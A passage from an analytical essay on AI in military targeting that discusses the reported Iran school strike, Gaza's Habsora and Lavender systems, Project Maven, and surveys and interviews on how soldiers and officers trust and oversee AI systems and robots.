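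If the reports are right, officers relied on the system for speed and disregarded its warnings. Automation bias explains the reliance but not the disregard, since an officer who trusted the platform completely would have stopped when it displayed an alert. The officers may have learned to dismiss alerts, as people who see many of them often do, but nobody has published how many warnings appeared or how many were justified.

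The weapon seems to have stayed within its limits, since in all the accounts the error was in the choice of target, not in the missile's flight. Newer Tomahawks can also receive a new target in flight, but that helps only if someone knows the old one is wrong. People had had about ten years to discover the mistake, so a few more minutes of flight would have made no difference unless someone used them to check the building.

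Pace is a weaker excuse than it seems, because spending ten minutes rechecking each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. A thorough review would take longer, but the targets were fixed sites on a list planned long in advance, and Semafor's sources said that reviewers normally look over such targets in the last day or two before a strike.

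The military had lost much of its targeting skill before the software arrived, so deskilling by AI cannot fully explain the shortage of reviewers. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. According to The Decoder, he could barely find people for the work as early as 2017. Shanahan also saw no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, a position close to the tool argument's view of responsibility.

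Official statements have added little. President Trump blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but did not accept responsibility, and he said the school was on an active base. EconoTimes reported in late October that AI's role remained unresolved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported findings show a violation of the laws of war and not a blameless mistake. That conclusion would hold whether or not Maven proposed the site.

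Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could work well if the software compares new satellite images with old ones. But if it relies on the same outdated database, it will repeat the error and make it look more authoritative, as Patriot's identification check did in 2003.

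AI can also introduce an error long before anyone proposes a target. During the same war, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military began to plan a response. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that its writers had used AI. A commander who carefully reviews a proposed attack on such a ship may still approve it, because the review starts from the false report.

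### Separating the machine from its orders

Armies often adopt software and loosen their rules at the same time, and the effects multiply. In a hypothetical example, an army without software makes 50 strikes a month, and under its rules each strike kills an average of 2 civilians. Software raises the number of strikes to 500, and looser rules raise the average to 20 deaths per strike. Civilian deaths then rise from 100 a month to 10,000.

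| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| With software | 1,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |

Either change alone adds 900 deaths, but both together add 9,900, so 8,100 of those deaths occur only when the changes are combined. A critic of the software can truthfully say that there would have been 9,000 fewer deaths without it, and a defender can say the same about the change in rules. There may therefore be no single right answer to what share of the harm in Gaza was "due to AI".

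The IDF says it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021. Eleven days of fighting that May killed about 260 people in Gaza, or roughly 24 a day. In the first seven weeks of the 2023 war, the Gaza authorities counted more than 13,000 deaths, or roughly 270 a day. The IDF had Habsora in both wars, yet the daily death rate was about eleven times as high in the second, which suggests that the software alone explains rather little. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules either, because the two wars had different aims, the second included a ground invasion, and Lavender's reported role was in the second.

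The same difficulty arises in Somalia. Shabibi found no evidence that Project Maven's arrival there in December 2017 reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm increased. This counts against the promise that better detection would spare civilians. It is weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for American strikes in Somalia that March.

Machines can also influence the rules. A commander with 50 known targets has no use for permission to attack thousands of junior fighters, but would use it with a list of 37,000 names. In Gaza, the influence reportedly ran mostly the other way, as the army first decided to attack fighters of every rank and then used Lavender to find the names. But that decision would have been hard to carry out without the software, and officers may have known this when they made it. Bode and Huelss's theory of shifting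 norms predicts that such permissions will outlast the emergency.

An army could learn more from its own records. When a headquarters changes only its software or only its rules, analysts can compare review times, rejection rates and later-confirmed errors before and after the change. The IDF and the Pentagon have changed their procedures during these wars, so they may already hold the data for at least part of this comparison.

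## What operators and officers say

Researchers without access to military records can still interview or survey the people who use the machines. The answers can establish how attached soldiers feel to a machine, how far they trust it, and whether they feel responsible for what it does, but not whether it changed anyone's decisions, since people often fail to notice such a change in themselves.

### Robots that disarm bombs

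For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Julie Carpenter individually interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists who used remote-controlled robots to inspect and disarm explosives from a safe distance. She wanted to know how they felt about the robots, partly because attachment might affect their decisions when using them.

The specialists described the robots as important tools and did not expect the same things of them as of human teammates. But they often gave the robots names and genders, according to PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013). Someone might explain their anger at losing a robot by calling it a valuable tool, then add "poor little guy" or mention that they had held a funeral for it. Some of this was probably joking. In a later book chapter by Carpenter, the specialists' explanations for this behaviour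 include humour, boredom, loneliness and how long they had worked with a particular robot.

Nature World News (2013) reported that robots often became an extension of the operator, and that some soldiers could tell who was driving one from the way it moved. In *The Professor of Robot Love* (Center for the Study of the Drone), Carpenter compares this to how people put a sense of themselves into a video-game character, and calls the soldiers' reactions very normal.

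This finding helps the tool argument, because someone who experiences a robot as an extra pair of hands is unlikely to think the robot made the decision. But attachment could still do harm. Armstrong suggests in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that an operator might care too much about a robot to send it into danger, and a person might then have to approach a bomb instead.

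The soldiers denied that their feelings ever affected their performance, but we cannot verify that from interviews. Mission logs would be better evidence if they recorded whether teams held back a robot they had used for a year more often than a new one. These robots also did not propose targets, so the interviews are little evidence of how soldiers treat a machine's advice.

### Stress among drone crews

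Surveys of drone crews mostly support Dumouchel, who doubts some critics' claim that distance makes killing feel like a game. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of the research, concludes that drone operators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) about as often as some combat troops. It cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues, in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. Operators have flashbacks to footage of strikes. Many also suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress from taking part in something that violates their moral beliefs.

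An Israeli survey had more reassuring results. For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016), Gal, Shelef and colleagues gave five psychological questionnaires to 41 drone operators, 78% of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that would suggest a diagnosis. The researchers worked for the Israeli military, so some operators may have been reluctant to admit problems.

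Both results are consistent with most crew members coping well while a minority suffer badly. If 8.2% of a group of 41 developed PTSD, that would be about three people, too few to change the group's average much. Neither result suggests that crews generally regard killing as a game.

This evidence depends on what crews see. *Relation homme-robot* (Martinez, Coste and Taravella, 2012), a study for a research institute of the French defence ministry, notes that long-range weapons once took soldiers away from the battlefield, but precise sensors now show them the direct results of their attacks. Such images may never reach an officer who approves a name on a list, or a commander who launches a weapon that searches for targets beyond radio range, so findings about drone crews may not apply to them.

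Distress after a strike is also weak evidence that a crew showed restraint before it. A pilot may feel terrible about an attack and still carry out the next one in the same way. To find out whether distress makes crews more careful, researchers would have to compare how the same crews acted before and after a strike that distressed them.

### When officers trust AI

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Software randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its purpose, how much it did without a person, and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust in the technology. Because the features varied independently,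 Lushenko could separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of precision and casualties.

Officers rated their trust in fully autonomous systems at 0.59 on average, and in systems that shared control with a person at 0.68, on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always bring more trust. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

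This counts against Lambert's fear that machines will impress commanders so much that they give up their decisions. It also supports defenders of semi-autonomous weapons, because the officers who may one day command these systems seem to want the kind of shared control that the tool argument assumes.

The same result is a problem for the argument that fully autonomous weapons are tools like any other. Officers trusted them less than the other systems, even though the survey assigned both kinds of weapon the same precision and outcomes on average. If officers cared only about how well a weapon worked, its autonomy would have made no difference to their trust.

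Their resistance was fairly mild, however. Even fully autonomous systems scored above 0.5, the neutral point. Moving from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, while moving from the fewest civilian casualties to the most lowered it by 0.31. Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. Manufacturers might therefore overcome much of the resistance if they could persuade officers that an autonomous weapon was very accurate.

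Lushenko believes the officers' concern for civilians contradicts Renic and Schwarz's argument that such weapons erode moral restraint. But Renic and Schwarz are worried about the effects of routine use, and these officers were judging hypothetical systems in a survey that took a few minutes. Their answers show that they were concerned for civilians in October 2023, before routine use of such a weapon could have weakened that concern.

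The sample was also small. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses and says they do not represent the US military as a whole. That article presents the survey as a study of trust on the battlefield, while the 2026 paper applies it to high-level strategic decisions. The survey's scenario, an army using a new technology in a war, seems to fit the battlefield better.

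### What soldiers want from a weapon

Ordinary soldiers disagree more openly. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, after field exercises and online. Some said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon. Others wanted a human to oversee it, give permission or pull the trigger, and some would let AI identify, target and attack by itself.

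Many of the operators' and officers' concerns, such as weight, battery life, ruggedness and the risk of malfunction, would apply to any weapon. They expected the machines to make their units more effective but did not regard them as teammates, which fits the argument that robotic weapons are tools. But they also made demands that nobody makes of a rifle. They wanted the weapon to explain how it had reached its output, and they wanted commanders and operators to be able to control it at every stage, especially through an emergency stop. Some expected to have to stay close to the machine and watch it more carefully, so it would save less labour than intended.

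Soldiers' standards seemed to loosen as the questions became more specific. In free-text answers, they asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some asked for 100%. In another questionnaire, the average confidence they required from an AI before acting on its output against a particular kind of target was 70–80%. If the AI's stated confidence were accurate, outputs at 75% confidence would be wrong one time in four.

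That comparison is only suggestive. Only 22 people answered the second questionnaire, which also covered steps before an attack, and acting on a doubtful detection may only mean taking a closer look. Mezzacappa and colleagues also acknowledge that they should have distinguished more clearly between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Still, if the difference is real, an army that asks soldiers for a general standard may overestimate the standard they would actually apply.

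### How firm the resistance is

Younger people may be more accepting. In November 2023, Lushenko gave his survey to nearly 500 American university students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who described the responsibility gap, discusses these generational differences with Lushenko in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke). He offers two explanations for why people who grow up with a technology worry about it less. They may have learned that the old fears were silly, or the fears may have been right and people may no longer notice the harm. Survey results cannot show which explanation is right, because young officers would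 report more trust in both cases.

Finnish officers appear to have changed their views within two years. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025. They received 134 responses, a response rate of 69%. Most respondents supported using AI for demanding military tasks if humans stayed involved in decisions, and many wrote that a person must always be responsible for lethal force.

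One question was whether armies should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In the autumn 2025 group, most of the answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limits would only give an enemy the advantage. The change between courses may partly reflect who attended, since each course has different students. But it also fits Bode and Huelss's theory that repeated use changes what armies consider acceptable, as well as the simpler explanation that AI had become much better.

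The Finnish officers' condition is less strict than it sounds. Turunen and Keinonen summarise it as having a human on the loop, but in many comments the officers say humans should have the last word, which seems closer to a human in the loop. Two officers could therefore both support "human involvement" and disagree about whether a weapon may fire before anyone has approved the target.

Lushenko says in the podcast that military culture has also taught senior officers to support systems they distrust, because their leaders describe AI as essential for staying ahead of an enemy. If he is right, scepticism is a weaker safeguard than defenders hope, because an officer who doubts a machine's recommendations may still approve them quickly when superiors and subordinates all expect it.

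### French research on infantry and robots

In *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé*, Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the research centre of France's Saint-Cyr military academy, considers how robots might change soldiers' behaviour under fire. He starts from earlier work by the French officer Michel Goya on how people behave in combat. Most of the article is forecast, and it does not represent the French army's official position.

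| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| In demonstration exercises, infantry often move at the robots' pace | Observation |
| Soldiers under fire cannot also control a robot | Inference from Goya's work on attention in combat |
| A robot that goes first will make frightened soldiers more willing to advance | Forecast |
| In a disorderly retreat, soldiers will leave their protection to the robots | Forecast |
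| Soldiers will trust a remote-controlled robot if its operator is a comrade close to the fighting | Forecast |

The observation about pace is the most useful for the feedback reply. De Boisboissel describes infantry who keep turning round to see whether the robot is following, and who concentrate on getting it across streams and through woods. The unit waits for the robot to get into position before starting each new phase. The robot has changed how these soldiers fight, even though it has stayed within its limits and nobody has ordered them to serve it.

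This is a modest change, though. Soldiers also wait for trucks and heavy guns, and a faster robot might solve the problem. Demonstrations may exaggerate the change because they are meant to show off the robot, and a unit under real fire might leave it behind. De Boisboissel says that a study of soldiers' behaviour under fire, with and without robots, would be a great help.

If his forecast about retreats is right, the effect would be more serious, because soldiers who rely on a robot to cover them may stop covering one another. An army could test this in exercises with simulated ammunition by giving half the units a robot, ordering a sudden withdrawal, and counting how many soldiers in each group turn to provide covering fire.

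In 2012, Martinez and colleagues made a broader forecast that robots would stop being mere tools and become "autonomous actors" that military units would have to integrate. The soldiers in the 2025 American survey did not yet see robots that way.

### Reported trust and actual decisions

The West Point study measured both what people said about AI and what they did with its advice. On a general scale of trust in AI, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues also found that people's stated beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they would make an error by following it.

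The groups' answers to a more specific question, whether AI is more accurate than humans, matched their behaviour better. Civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. The cadets also found AI more exciting than the civilians did and worried more about its dangers, so a single trust score leaves out much of what they think about AI. With only two groups, the match between answers and behaviour may be a coincidence.

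The clearest difference between surveys and experiments is in how much people demand of a machine. One of Lushenko's officers wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable, but Holbrook's participants, who were not recruited as soldiers, usually deferred to a robot without knowing that its advice was random. An officer in a war may not know a system's error rate either, and a 95% standard gives no protection if the officer can't tell whether the system meets it.

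Surveys that ask officers whether they want to keep the final decision have a similar weakness, because they don't measure how carefully officers would make it. An officer could sincerely tell a researcher that AI must never have the last word, then approve each name on a list in 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza.

A questionnaire given alongside a test with planted errors can help explain why a reviewer missed them. If an officer reports little trust in the software but approves nearly everything, the cause is more likely pressure from superiors or lack of time, and a course on automation bias would do little good. The course might help an officer who reports great trust.
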